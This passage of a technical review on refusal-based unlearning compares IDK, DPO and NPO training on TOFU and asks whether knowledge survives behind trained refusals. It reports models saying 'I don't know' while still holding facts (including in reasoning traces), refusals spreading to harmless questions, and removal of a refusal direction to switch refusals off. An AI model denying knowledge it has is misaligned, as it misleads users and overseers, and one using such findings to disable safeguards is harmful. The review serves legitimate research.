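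The decline came mainly from the real authors and world facts. ROUGE on the remaining invented authors, which AP trains on, stayed stable to the end. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the shrinking retain set caused the decline. By the last round it held only 400 pairs, and a model can easily make the answers to so few questions far more probable than a refusal. $W$ then becomes small, which weakens the protection everywhere.

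They added examples from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of general instructions, to keep the retain set at or above 2,000 examples. This largely prevented the late decline, but it does not confirm their explanation, because the Alpaca examples also added variety. A retain set that contains only invented authors does not train the model to keep answering questions about Paris, whatever the value of $W$.

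Unrelated data may not protect the closest subjects either. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) took its unlearning requests from ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and found that the existing methods it tested performed much worse when 90% of the retained examples came from other sources. In Yuan and colleagues' last round, the 400 remaining questions about authors could still protect closely related subjects, while Alpaca covered other subjects. A developer may struggle to find enough similar data to retain when the request concerns private details or rare material.

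### Prompts that contain both kinds of question

The tests so far use one question per prompt. Jeung and colleagues put two in the same prompt, numbered 1 and 2. In one example, the first question is how the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents influenced his writing, which the model should have forgotten. The second is whether Marit Hagen has won any awards, which it should still know. The model should decline to answer the first question and answer the second by naming Hagen's Nordic Literary Prize.

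They score how much of each correct answer appears in the reply, from 0 to 1, by averaging ROUGE, similarity in meaning and a language model's judgment. Their separability score, SEPS, is

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\text{RIS}-\text{FIS},\,0)$$

where RIS is the average score on the retained questions and FIS the average on the forget questions, each taken over both orders. A model that answers everything gets zero, as does one that refuses everything. So does a model that always answers the first question and refuses the second, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other.

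Refusal-trained models came close to that last pattern. When the retained question came first, the models answered it and withheld the forget answer, which looks like success. In the reverse order, they tended to answer the forget question and refuse the retained one. When both questions were retained ones, the models scored lower on the second than on a forget question asked alone. Models trained with gradient ascent and similar methods failed differently, losing the retained answer too whenever a forget question appeared anywhere in the prompt.

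Jeung and colleagues attribute the refusal-trained models' behaviour to training on single questions. Every reply in the training data is either a complete answer or a complete refusal, so the model never has to switch between the two within a reply. The numbering may also matter. In ordinary refusal training, the refusal starts right after the question, but a reply to a numbered prompt starts with "1.", so a model that learned to refuse at the first token could easily fail to refuse there.

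Their remedy, mixed-prompt IDK training (MP-IDK), joins a retained question $q_r$ and a forget question $q_f$ in one prompt. The target reply contains the true answer $a_r$ to the first and a refusal $a_{\text{IDK}}$ to the second. The loss is the usual one, averaged over the tokens of both answers, and training uses both orders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(q_r,q_f,a_r,a_{\text{IDK}})+\mathcal{L}(q_f,q_r,a_{\text{IDK}},a_r)\big]$$

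To make this loss small, the model has to match each part of its reply to the content of the question. The loss will not be small if the model refuses everything, answers everything, or uses position to decide what to refuse.

On the 1% task, MP-IDK kept its scores high on the retained question and low on the forget question in both orders. The SEPS scores, which combine the two orders, were:

| TOFU task | IDK with ordinary retain loss | IDK+AP | MP-IDK |
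|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The benefit also extended to longer prompts. Jeung and colleagues tested 180 prompts containing up to four questions of each kind. Most other methods either answered all the questions or refused them all, while MP-IDK still distinguished between the two kinds.

The paper describes the cost to single-question performance as slight, which is fair for the 1% task but understates the cost on the others. On the 10% task, the judge model scored MP-IDK's replies to single forget questions at 0.40 for the true information they contained, compared with 0.05 for IDK+AP. On the 5% task, MP-IDK's ROUGE score on single retained questions was 0.08, compared with 0.75 for IDK+AP, although the judge model gave MP-IDK a much higher score of 0.58. A developer who expects mostly single questions might well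 prefer IDK+AP.

Even MP-IDK relies on the two questions being separable. *BLUR* (2025) includes questions that require knowledge of both Harry Potter, which the model should forget, and *The Lord of the Rings*, which it should retain. Under all five unlearning methods tested, most replies revealed little or nothing about Harry Potter but also gave little correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*.

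### Retained questions close to the boundary

Better retain data can also limit how far refusals spread. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger disaster and tested it on three kinds of nearby question. Some were close in meaning, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. Some shared only the sentence form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. Others shared only a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.

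One of the methods tested, JensUn, trains the model towards the reply "No idea". When its retain set covered related topics but none of these near misses, accuracy fell from 44% to zero on the questions closest in meaning, from 36% to 24% on those with the same form, and from 70% to 64% on those that shared a word. Adding near misses to the retain set, with different ones held back for the test, raised average accuracy on all retained questions from 45.7% to 49.1%, compared with 51.1% for the original model.

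*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced JensUn, reported an earlier, more reassuring result. It counted refusals and garbled refusals in 4,000 replies to questions near the forgotten topics. The overall rate was 4.2%, ranging from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for subjects near the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. But these questions came from the retain set used in training, or were paraphrases of questions in it, so the rate could be considerably higher for nearby questions that the training data didn't cover.

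Peleg and colleagues also changed the method. Their version, JensUn++, puts half the weight of the retain loss on the first token, since a reply that starts wrongly rarely recovers. It also pairs each retained question with a forget question of the same form, such as two fill-in-the-blank questions, so that the model can't use the form to tell when to refuse. After the model unlearned four topics in turn, its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6% on all retained questions and from 44.0% to 38.7% on the questions closest in meaning.

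## Comparison with preference training: DPO, NPO and safety training

The IDK objective raises the probability of a refusal but has no term for the true answer, so that answer can stay almost as probable as before. Direct preference optimization (DPO) acts on both probabilities. Developers normally use it to train a model on pairs of replies, one of which a person preferred. For unlearning, they make the refusal the preferred reply and the true answer the rejected one.

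### The DPO and NPO losses

DPO measures change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Let $\theta$ be the weights in training and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference model. For a forget-set question $x$ with true answer $y$ and refusal $y'$, the changes in log-probability so far are

$$\Delta_{\text{refusal}}=\log\frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}{p(y'\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \Delta_{\text{answer}}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}$$

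With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ as in the answer preservation loss, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{refusal}}-\Delta_{\text{answer}})\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss compares how much the log-probabilities of the refusal and the original answer have changed from the reference model. It falls as the gap between these changes widens in the refusal's favor, whether the refusal has gained probability or the answer has lost it.

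Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, removed the preferred reply from this loss. Their method, NPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta_{\text{answer}}\big)\big]$$

The IDK objective raises the probability of the refusal, and lowers the probability of the true answer only as a side effect. DPO targets both changes directly. NPO lowers the probability of the true answer without specifying a replacement. Researchers usually combine each objective with a loss on retained data.

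The gradients show how hard each method pushes:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[W_{\text{DPO}}\,\nabla\big(\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big)\big],\qquad W_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta_{\text{refusal}}-\Delta_{\text{answer}})}}$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W_{\text{NPO}}\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big],\qquad W_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta_{\text{answer}}}}$$

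NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

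### A worked example

With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's weight is 0.5 and NPO's is 1 before training, when the log-probabilities of the refusal and the answer have not changed. If DPO then raises the refusal's log-probability by 20 and leaves the answer's unchanged, its weight falls to $1/(1+e^{2})\approx0.12$, less than a quarter of its initial value. For NPO's weight to shrink by the same factor, from 1 to 0.24, the answer's log-probability must fall by 20.

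A refusal's log-probability can easily rise by 20. If the refusal has ten tokens, each with probability 0.05, its log-probability is about −30, and raising each token's probability to 0.37 brings it to −10. An answer whose log-probability falls by 20 becomes almost 500 million times less probable. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, that drop would take each token's probability from 0.97 to 0.36. DPO's weight can therefore become small while the answer's probability barely changes, whereas NPO's becomes small only if the answer becomes much less probable. But NPO's weight depends only on the probability of the whole answer, so a very large drop in the first few tokens would also shrink it and could leave the probabilities of the tokens that carry the fact unchanged.

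DPO gives its two halves the same weight, so it may seem odd that the refusal should do most of the moving. The reason is probably how confident the model already is. When training nudges a token's score, the token's log-probability changes by $1-p$ times the nudge, where $p$ is its current probability. That factor is 0.95 for a refusal token at 0.05 but only 0.03 for an answer token at 0.97. Early in training the refusal is therefore about thirty times as responsive as a well-memorised answer, and by the time the answer starts to give way, the weight has already shrunk. (This treats each score as separately adjustable, which is only roughly true of a network with shared weights.)

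The push on the answer doesn't fall to zero, though. A model that spreads its refusals evenly over a pool of 100 can give each one a probability of at most 0.01, or a log-probability of −4.6. Starting from −30, the log-probability can rise by at most about 25, which leaves DPO's weight at 0.08. Enough further training at that weight could still gradually lower the answer's probability.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the raising and lowering halves of the DPO loss separately. They trained Pythia-2.8B on a general collection of preference pairs, then estimated at each earlier checkpoint whether an update on one half would make the fully trained model's replies more or less probable. On new prompts of the same kind, the raising half accounted for most of the effect, and the lowering half had no clear effect.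 On prompts from another collection, the lowering half had the larger effect late in training. The experiments did not involve refusals to forget-set questions, so they support the worked example only indirectly.

They also tested NPO on TOFU's 5% task with two small Llama models, and the updates moved steadily towards the replies the finished model would give. So NPO does have a replacement answer, although the loss doesn't specify one. An earlier analysis they cite found that the probability taken from one reply goes to alternatives the model already favours, and these may be false. Yuan and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model to name an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, and it answered Fatima Al-Sabah instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the correct answer.

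### How the methods compare on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared all these methods on a Llama-2-7B chat model, with ten epochs of training and five runs each. On the 1% task, several older methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and three versions of NPO came close to a perfect score. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while preserving most of the model's utility. With a more heavily weighted retain loss, it kept forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 even when forgetting 90% of the data.

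These results made NPO a standard baseline. However, each method's results come from the epoch where its forget quality peaked, and a developer could not find that epoch without a retrained model to compare against.

The models trained with the IDK objective and DPO tended to reply "I don't know" even to common-sense questions. Zhang and colleagues concede that this may be tolerable if the developer only wants to block certain content. They object that the replies don't resemble those of a retrained model, whereas NPO with a retain loss produced fluent sentences in the right form but with incorrect facts. Someone who thinks a false biography is worse than a refusal would rank the methods differently.

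Maini and colleagues reported that the original DPO loss was "unstable and difficult to optimize", but they gave no figures. Later researchers trained models with it on TOFU and mostly found that the models lost utility. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, combined DPO with an ordinary retain loss and reported a forget quality of 0.27 and a utility of 0.58 on the 1% task. On the 5% and 10% tasks, utility was only 0.02 and 0.05, and forget quality was far below the threshold. The instability Maini and colleagues reported may have come from their settings.

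The table gives Yuan and colleagues' results for ROUGE and the probability of the true answer on the forget set, along with model utility. All three methods used the ordinary retain loss.

| TOFU task | Method | ROUGE | Probability | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | IDK | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1% | DPO | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1% | NPO | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 5% | IDK | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
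| 5% | DPO | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 10% | IDK | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10% | DPO | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

On the 1% task, DPO left the true answers more probable than the IDK objective did, although of the two only DPO has a term that lowers their probability. Training on this task takes very few updates, and DPO's weight starts at 0.5 and then falls, so the retain loss may have outweighed it. On the larger tasks, which take more updates, DPO lowered the true answers' probability more than the IDK objective did, but much less than NPO did.

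NPO's high ROUGE scores come mostly from similar wording, not leaked facts. A model that had never seen the forget set scored 0.41 on the 10% task because its invented answers followed the same sentence patterns as the true ones. NPO did leak some facts, though. Yuan and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether each reply implied the true answer. On the 1% task, 11 of the 40 replies did so after NPO, compared with 5 after DPO and none after IDK training. A model may therefore still reveal a fact even when it gives the original wording a low probability.

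NPO also did more damage to general knowledge when the forget set consisted of real people. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.51 to zero with NPO, to 0.09 with DPO and to 0.25 with the IDK objective. NPO kept a little utility on neighbouring people (0.21), while DPO and the IDK objective kept none.

The reference model also causes trouble when requests arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues had a model forget 1% of TOFU at a time, and under NPO its utility dropped to almost nothing within a few rounds, although NPO had coped with forgetting 10% at once. Each round used the latest model as its reference, which resets NPO's weight to 1, so the weight no longer limits the updates. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilised utility, but the developer then has to store a model that still contains the deleted data. The IDK objective needs no reference model, and it was the only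 existing method tested that did not drive utility close to zero in this experiment.

Other comparisons are mixed on NPO. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) found that NPO forgot most aggressively on the 10% task but lost considerable utility on the retained data. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) analyzed gradients and found that gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO does, as expected from NPO's shrinking weight. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) say that relying on negative feedback alone often leads to nonsensical or inconsistent replies.

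*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) still mislabels the IDK objective, describing it as using direct preference optimization.

### Ordinary safety training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a simpler way to train models on human preferences, not as an unlearning method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older procedure, in which people rank a model's replies, developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce high-scoring replies. DPO skips the scoring model and trains directly on the ranked pairs. In some datasets, another language model does the ranking. For safety training, the prompts include harmful requests, and the preferred reply is usually a refusal.

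In preference training, the sigmoid in the DPO loss is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen reply to the rejected one. In unlearning, nobody compares the replies, and the developer decides in advance that every refusal ranks above every true answer. If people did rank the two replies to the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, most would presumably choose "historical fiction", which is correct and helpful. The training pair is formatted as a judgment about which reply is better, but it encodes the developer's decision about what the model may disclose.

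Safety training also uses different prompts from unlearning. In unlearning, the developer knows exactly which content to block, but safety training needs a broad range of prompts because it has to cover requests that nobody has written down yet. Developers usually also include harmless prompts, for which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Unlearning with DPO has no such pairs, because the refusal is preferred in every pair. The ordinary retain loss raises the probability of the right answers but doesn't compare them with refusals. The answer preservation loss adds that comparison. It is in effect a preference loss, without a reference model, that favours the answer over the refusal on retained questions. Yuan and colleagues found that adding it to DPO kept utility high on TOFU.

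Safety training and unlearning differ most in what the developer promises. Safety training is meant to make a model behave helpfully and harmlessly, and developers don't claim that it deletes what the model knows. A model that declines to explain how a poison works may still know, and "I can't help with that" is true either way. Unlearning is supposed to affect the knowledge itself, and the answer "I don't know" implies that it has.

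### First tokens and refusal directions

Safety refusals seem to share a weakness with trained "I don't know" answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training in models such as Llama-2 and Gemma mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply begins without a refusal, the training has much less influence on the rest. The paper therefore proposes limiting how much later fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for those first tokens.

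The IDK objective produces a similar pattern because its forget-set loss never includes the true answer. Safety training with DPO includes the whole rejected reply, so it could lower the probability of every token in it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the shallowness depends partly on how developers train. The study measured how far training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe replies. In all three models tested, training in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO.

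A model may also still recognise a harmful reply after it has stopped refusing. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's activations there. The activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the reply got longer.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one direction in each tested chat model's activation space that controls whether the model refuses. When researchers removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal in these models therefore depends on something separable from knowledge of the subject.

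Later work complicates the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed its refusal.

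The most relevant result for "I don't know" comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more like one another than like refusals based on a model's limited abilities or an unclear question. Yet steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more, including when it should answer. The study attributes this to a core of shared internal features, with other features that vary by category and shape the style of the refusal.

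If IDK training strengthens that shared core, it would help explain why refusals spread so readily to unrelated questions, though the study did not test models after unlearning. Some unlearning methods deliberately use this connection. Ren and colleagues describe one that moves the model's activations on forget-set data into the region where it already refuses. Its developers located that region using both harmful requests and nonsensical questions. Another method, ReVa, also uses a refusal direction.

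### Unlearning, suppression or safety training

Researchers disagree about what to call refusal training on a forget set. Maini and colleagues list it among their four unlearning methods. They treat alignment with human values as a separate field, although they say one could frame it as "behavior level" unlearning. On their view, refusal training counts as unlearning because the task is to make the model stop answering questions about people a developer has named.

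Yuan and colleagues also count it as unlearning, but they divide the methods by whether the developer specifies the new reply. They call the IDK objective and DPO "targeted" because the developer specifies the reply, and they call gradient ascent and NPO "untargeted". This division is useful for predicting what a user will see, but it doesn't show what remains in the weights.

Yoon and colleagues instead class DPO as safety training, along with the IDK objective, and reserve the word "unlearning" for methods meant to remove the influence of the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. Part of their evidence is that models trained to refuse recovered forgotten names faster after further fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues' results also support this distinction, at least for the original wording of the answers, which had a much lower probability after NPO than after either IDK training or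 DPO on every TOFU task.

The grouping makes more sense than the name "safety training". Yoon and colleagues say that safety training aims to reduce unsafe output and encourage abstention when the model is uncertain. Unlearning with refusal placeholders instead trains a model to decline harmless questions, such as where an invented novelist was born, even when it has memorised the answer and is not uncertain. It also lacks the ranked replies and the breadth of prompts that safety training normally has.

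Ren and colleagues' term, "suppression-intended" unlearning, is more accurate. It classes refusal training as unlearning, which fits its purpose, without implying that the knowledge is gone. Their category is wider than Yoon and colleagues' because it also includes RMU and training on deliberately wrong answers. They class gradient ascent and NPO as "removal-intended". The word "intended" matters because, according to their survey, no theory guarantees that methods based on gradient ascent remove the influence of the data, and no direct experimental evidence shows that they do.

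## Whether the knowledge remains behind the refusal

The word "suppression" describes the aim of refusal training but doesn't specify how much of the knowledge remains afterward. To show that a model has what Gu and colleagues call masked knowledge, a researcher needs to observe the model refusing to answer a question and answering the same question correctly in another setting.

The other setting may be a different format, such as multiple choice, or a follow-up question in the same conversation. For reasoning models, it may be the text they write before the final answer. Researchers can also collect many replies to one question or examine the model's internal activations. The answer probabilities that Yuan and colleagues measured for real people are also evidence of this kind.

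### What a correct answer proves

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) tested refusal training on Phi-3-Mini, using facts about famous people that the model had learned in its original training. The model's recall score fell only from 0.48 to 0.45 on fill-in-the-blank questions and from 0.52 to 0.48 on direct questions. The model kept the knowledge but also kept answering, so the refusal training had hardly taken effect and was not masking what the model knew.

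Correct answers also need a baseline, because some can be guessed. One multiple-choice question from Miao and colleagues asks how an invented author's father influenced her books on leadership. The options are that he discouraged her from writing, focused solely on technical skills, provided practical examples of leadership, or had no influence. A reader who has never heard of the author would probably choose the practical examples, which is the correct answer.

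The published scores suggest that models often answer the test questions correctly without having seen the forget set. If the ideal accuracy is 25% and the worst is 100%, the scores imply that a Phi-1.5 model trained on the forget set got 63% of the questions right, while one that had never seen it got 61%. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 58% and 43%. A score of 60% would therefore show very little about whether a refusal-trained model still had the knowledge. Writing out the name of an invented prize would be much stronger evidence, since the model could hardly have guessed it.

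### How *Unlearners Can Lie* measures honesty

Gu and colleagues carried out the most direct test of masked knowledge after refusal training. They compared nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, using Zephyr-7B and, for some methods, Llama-3-8B. IDK+AP was the only refusal-training method. Three others disrupt the model's activations or predictions: RMU, its variant BLUR (unrelated to the benchmark of that name), and a method that evens out the next-token probabilities. The other five are related to gradient ascent and include NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and GradDiff, which adds a loss on retained data.

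For the forget set, they measured accuracy on the four-choice questions and the rejection rate (RR), which is the share of about 1,200 open questions that the model refuses. They then asked a follow-up after each refusal: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to reply yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counted as keeping to the first reply. The two-round rejection rate is

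$$\text{RR2R}=\text{RR}\times\frac{\text{refusals kept after the follow-up}}{\text{refusals in the first round}}$$

In a separate test, the researchers added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. As a control, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that chooses the fifth option because of its meaning should choose "I don't know" often and the weather sentence rarely. They also varied the layout to see whether the model's choice stayed the same.

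Several measures tested retained knowledge. One was the number of correct answers to general questions, and another was whether the model, when asked, judged its own earlier answer reasonable. A third was whether the model copied the pattern in worked examples where the correct option was always A.

None of the nine methods did well on everything. RMU preserved general knowledge, with 1,597 correct answers against 1,591 before unlearning, but the model refused only 1.4% of the open questions about the forget set and made up answers to others. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, it invented a description. NPO and GradDiff reduced the number of correct general answers to 53, while IDK+AP kept 1,502.

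### Refusals alongside correct choices

The most complete figures for refusal training come from Llama-3-8B. The model is listed as Qwen3-8B in the accompanying text, but as Llama in both the caption and the description of the experiments. All values are percentages, and the fifth option was always last.

| Method | Four-choice accuracy | Open questions refused | Refusals kept after follow-up | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
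|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| IDK+AP | 70.7 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| GradDiff | 27.8 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 27.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SimNPO | 28.4 | 0.0 | – | 57.2 | 57.2 |

Refusal training more than doubled the refusal rate and left accuracy almost unchanged. Zephyr trained with IDK+AP also refused relatively often while keeping high accuracy. Gu and colleagues conclude that the training masked the models' knowledge.

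The Llama figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points over all the questions. Unless it rose on the questions the model answered in open form, it fell by less than three points on the 15% that the model refused. The training therefore removed almost nothing that this test can detect. But the model may have refused mainly questions it already got wrong, in which case its refusals concealed little knowledge. The paper doesn't report multiple-choice accuracy on the refused questions alone, which would be needed to rule this out. This explanation is less plausible for Zephyr, which refused more questions, because a model that refuses enough questions must eventually refuse some it can answer.

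The objection that the model could be guessing is weaker here than it was for the invented authors. RMU lowers accuracy on the biology questions to around 30%, so the correct options are not obvious to every language model. However, RMU disrupts the whole subject, and a model that had never read the forget-set papers might still work out more of the answers than an RMU model does. No such model exists for WMDP, so nobody knows how much of the 70.7% depends on the forget set.

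Whether these refusals are lies depends on their wording. For IDK+AP, a language model turned the forget-set texts into questions about biological weapons, and the researchers paired them with ten stock refusals. One was "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." Like an ordinary safety refusal, that can be true even if the model still has the knowledge, so "I don't know" is much more open to the charge of dishonesty.

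### Choosing "I don't know" by its position

After NPO, Llama chose "I don't know" for 71% of the questions, but it wasn't admitting ignorance, because it chose a sentence about Californian weather just as often when that was the fifth option instead. The model was avoiding the first four options, whatever the fifth one was.

Gu and colleagues confirmed this on Zephyr by placing the extra option at random among the five positions. A model that always answers "E" then picks that option one time in five, regardless of its text. The model trained with NPO chose the extra option 19.2% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 17.7% when it was the irrelevant sentence. The figures were 20.8% and 19.9% for SimNPO, and 19.7% and 17.9% for GradDiff.

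IDK+AP did hardly better in the shuffled test, choosing "I don't know" 22.4% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 19.6%. The original Zephyr made the clearest distinction, at 9.9% and 3.7%. It is odd that a model with high four-choice accuracy so often chose an irrelevant remark about the weather. The likely reason is that the two tests record the model's answer differently. Accuracy comes from comparing the probabilities of the option letters, while the five-option test seems to use the reply the model writes. Refusal training had cut Zephyr's instruction-following score from 99.0% to 26.6%, so many of its written choices may have been close to random.

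Llama avoided that damage and still followed instructions perfectly after IDK+AP, but it chose "I don't know" slightly less often than before the training (9.8% compared with 12.1%). It had learned to refuse in open conversation, but this did not make it choose an option with the same meaning more often. This result would be expected if the training changed how the model begins a reply but not how it assesses its own knowledge.

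### Refusals that do not survive a follow-up

After IDK+AP, Llama maintained only 35.5% of its refusals when asked the follow-up question. Multiplied by the first-round rate, this gives a two-round rejection rate of 5.3%, no better than the model's 5.6% before unlearning.

A dropped refusal does not show that the model knew the answer, because the follow-up does not test whether it can give one. The model counts as inconsistent if it replies "no" or "not sure", and it may do so without being able to name a single relevant fact. If the model first said that it cannot provide information about bioterrorism, there is even less reason to expect a "yes", because that response did not claim ignorance.

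Conversational training may also contribute. A user who asks "are you really sure?" often wants the reply to change, and chat models may learn to change it. But the original Llama kept 94% of its refusals and the original Zephyr 83%. These percentages rest on few cases, roughly 70 refusals for Llama and 20 for Zephyr, and the models may have been especially confident in those. Refusal training covers only the first reply to a question, so it gives the model no practice in keeping that reply when the user questions it a turn later.

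The best reason for caution is that Zephyr kept only about 41% of its refusals when RMU had removed most of the knowledge before refusal training. A model can evidently stop refusing even when it retains little of the knowledge. The follow-up test shows how stable a refusal is, which matters to a user, but it provides little evidence about what remains in the weights.

### Answers in the reasoning trace

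Reasoning models can give stronger evidence, because the fact may appear in the text they write before refusing. To test this, *R-TOFU* adds a reasoning trace to each TOFU question. GPT-4o rewrote each question, which was about an invented author, to be about a real one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered the new version, and GPT-4o used the reasoning in that answer as a template for a trace about the invented author. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the resulting dataset.

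One question is which award the invented author Xin Lee Williams received for *The City That Crumbled*. The Northern Star Award appears several times in the trace, between pauses and second thoughts, and again in the final answer. An unlearning method therefore has to remove the award's name from both.

The three kinds of refusal training differ in how they treat the reasoning trace. Answer IDK keeps the original trace as input and computes the loss only on the final answer, which becomes a refusal. Direct IDK replaces the trace with a flat refusal, and Reasoned IDK replaces it with one written by GPT-4o that ends in uncertainty. For the question about the award, the GPT-4o trace includes questions about who Williams is and what the book is about, then ends without an answer.

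*R-TOFU* scores forgetting separately for the answer and the reasoning. The answer score combines word overlap, similarity in meaning and whether the reply implies the correct answer. For the reasoning, the benchmark matches each original step with the most similar step in the new trace, so reordering the same steps doesn't count as forgetting. GPT-4o also judges how much of the fact to be forgotten remains in the trace. Higher is better for every score in the table.

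| TOFU task | Training | Model utility | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1% | Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1% | Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 5% | Answer IDK | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 5% | Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5% | Reasoned IDK | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10% | Answer IDK | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
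| 10% | Direct IDK | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10% | Reasoned IDK | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The Answer IDK results on the 1% and 5% tasks are among the clearest cases of masked knowledge in the literature. The final answers mostly left out the facts, but the reasoning traces hardly changed. The score for the traces is a harmonic mean of three measures, so a score near zero means that the trace kept almost everything on at least one of them. The model cannot have guessed the name of a fictitious prize.

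The training almost guarantees this outcome, though. Answer IDK trains the model to write a refusal after reasoning that contains the answer, and nothing in the forget-set loss discourages that reasoning. The result shows that a model can state a fact and deny knowing it a line later, but not how often ordinary refusal training has this effect on models that write no reasoning.

Reasoned IDK kept its lead in average score on the two larger tasks, but it reduced utility most. The researchers trained each model for up to five epochs and reported results from the last epoch in which utility stayed above 0.6. On the 1% task, Reasoned IDK reached that limit after two epochs, compared with four for the others. On the 10% task, Reasoned IDK forgot little, and gradient ascent on the reasoning alone had a better average score, 0.45 compared with 0.40.

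Like a refusal, a high reasoning score doesn't prove that the model has forgotten a fact. It shows that the fact no longer appears in the trace, but a model trained to write confused reasoning may only have learned to leave the fact out. The researchers found some sign of this when they made the models answer with little or no reasoning. For most methods, overlap with the true answers fell more slowly during training than with normal reasoning. The model trained with Direct IDK seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth epoch when it reasoned normally, but it still reproduced much of the content when its reasoning was cut short.

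That comparison needs some care because Direct IDK's answer score in the table is only 0.34 at the same epoch, which is hard to reconcile with complete forgetting. The general pattern is still plausible, because Direct IDK always places the first refusal in the reasoning, so a model that skips the reasoning loses the text that normally leads it to refuse.

All these results come from one model and traces that GPT-4o wrote. A model whose reasoning developed through its own training might store the facts differently.

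### One reply compared with many

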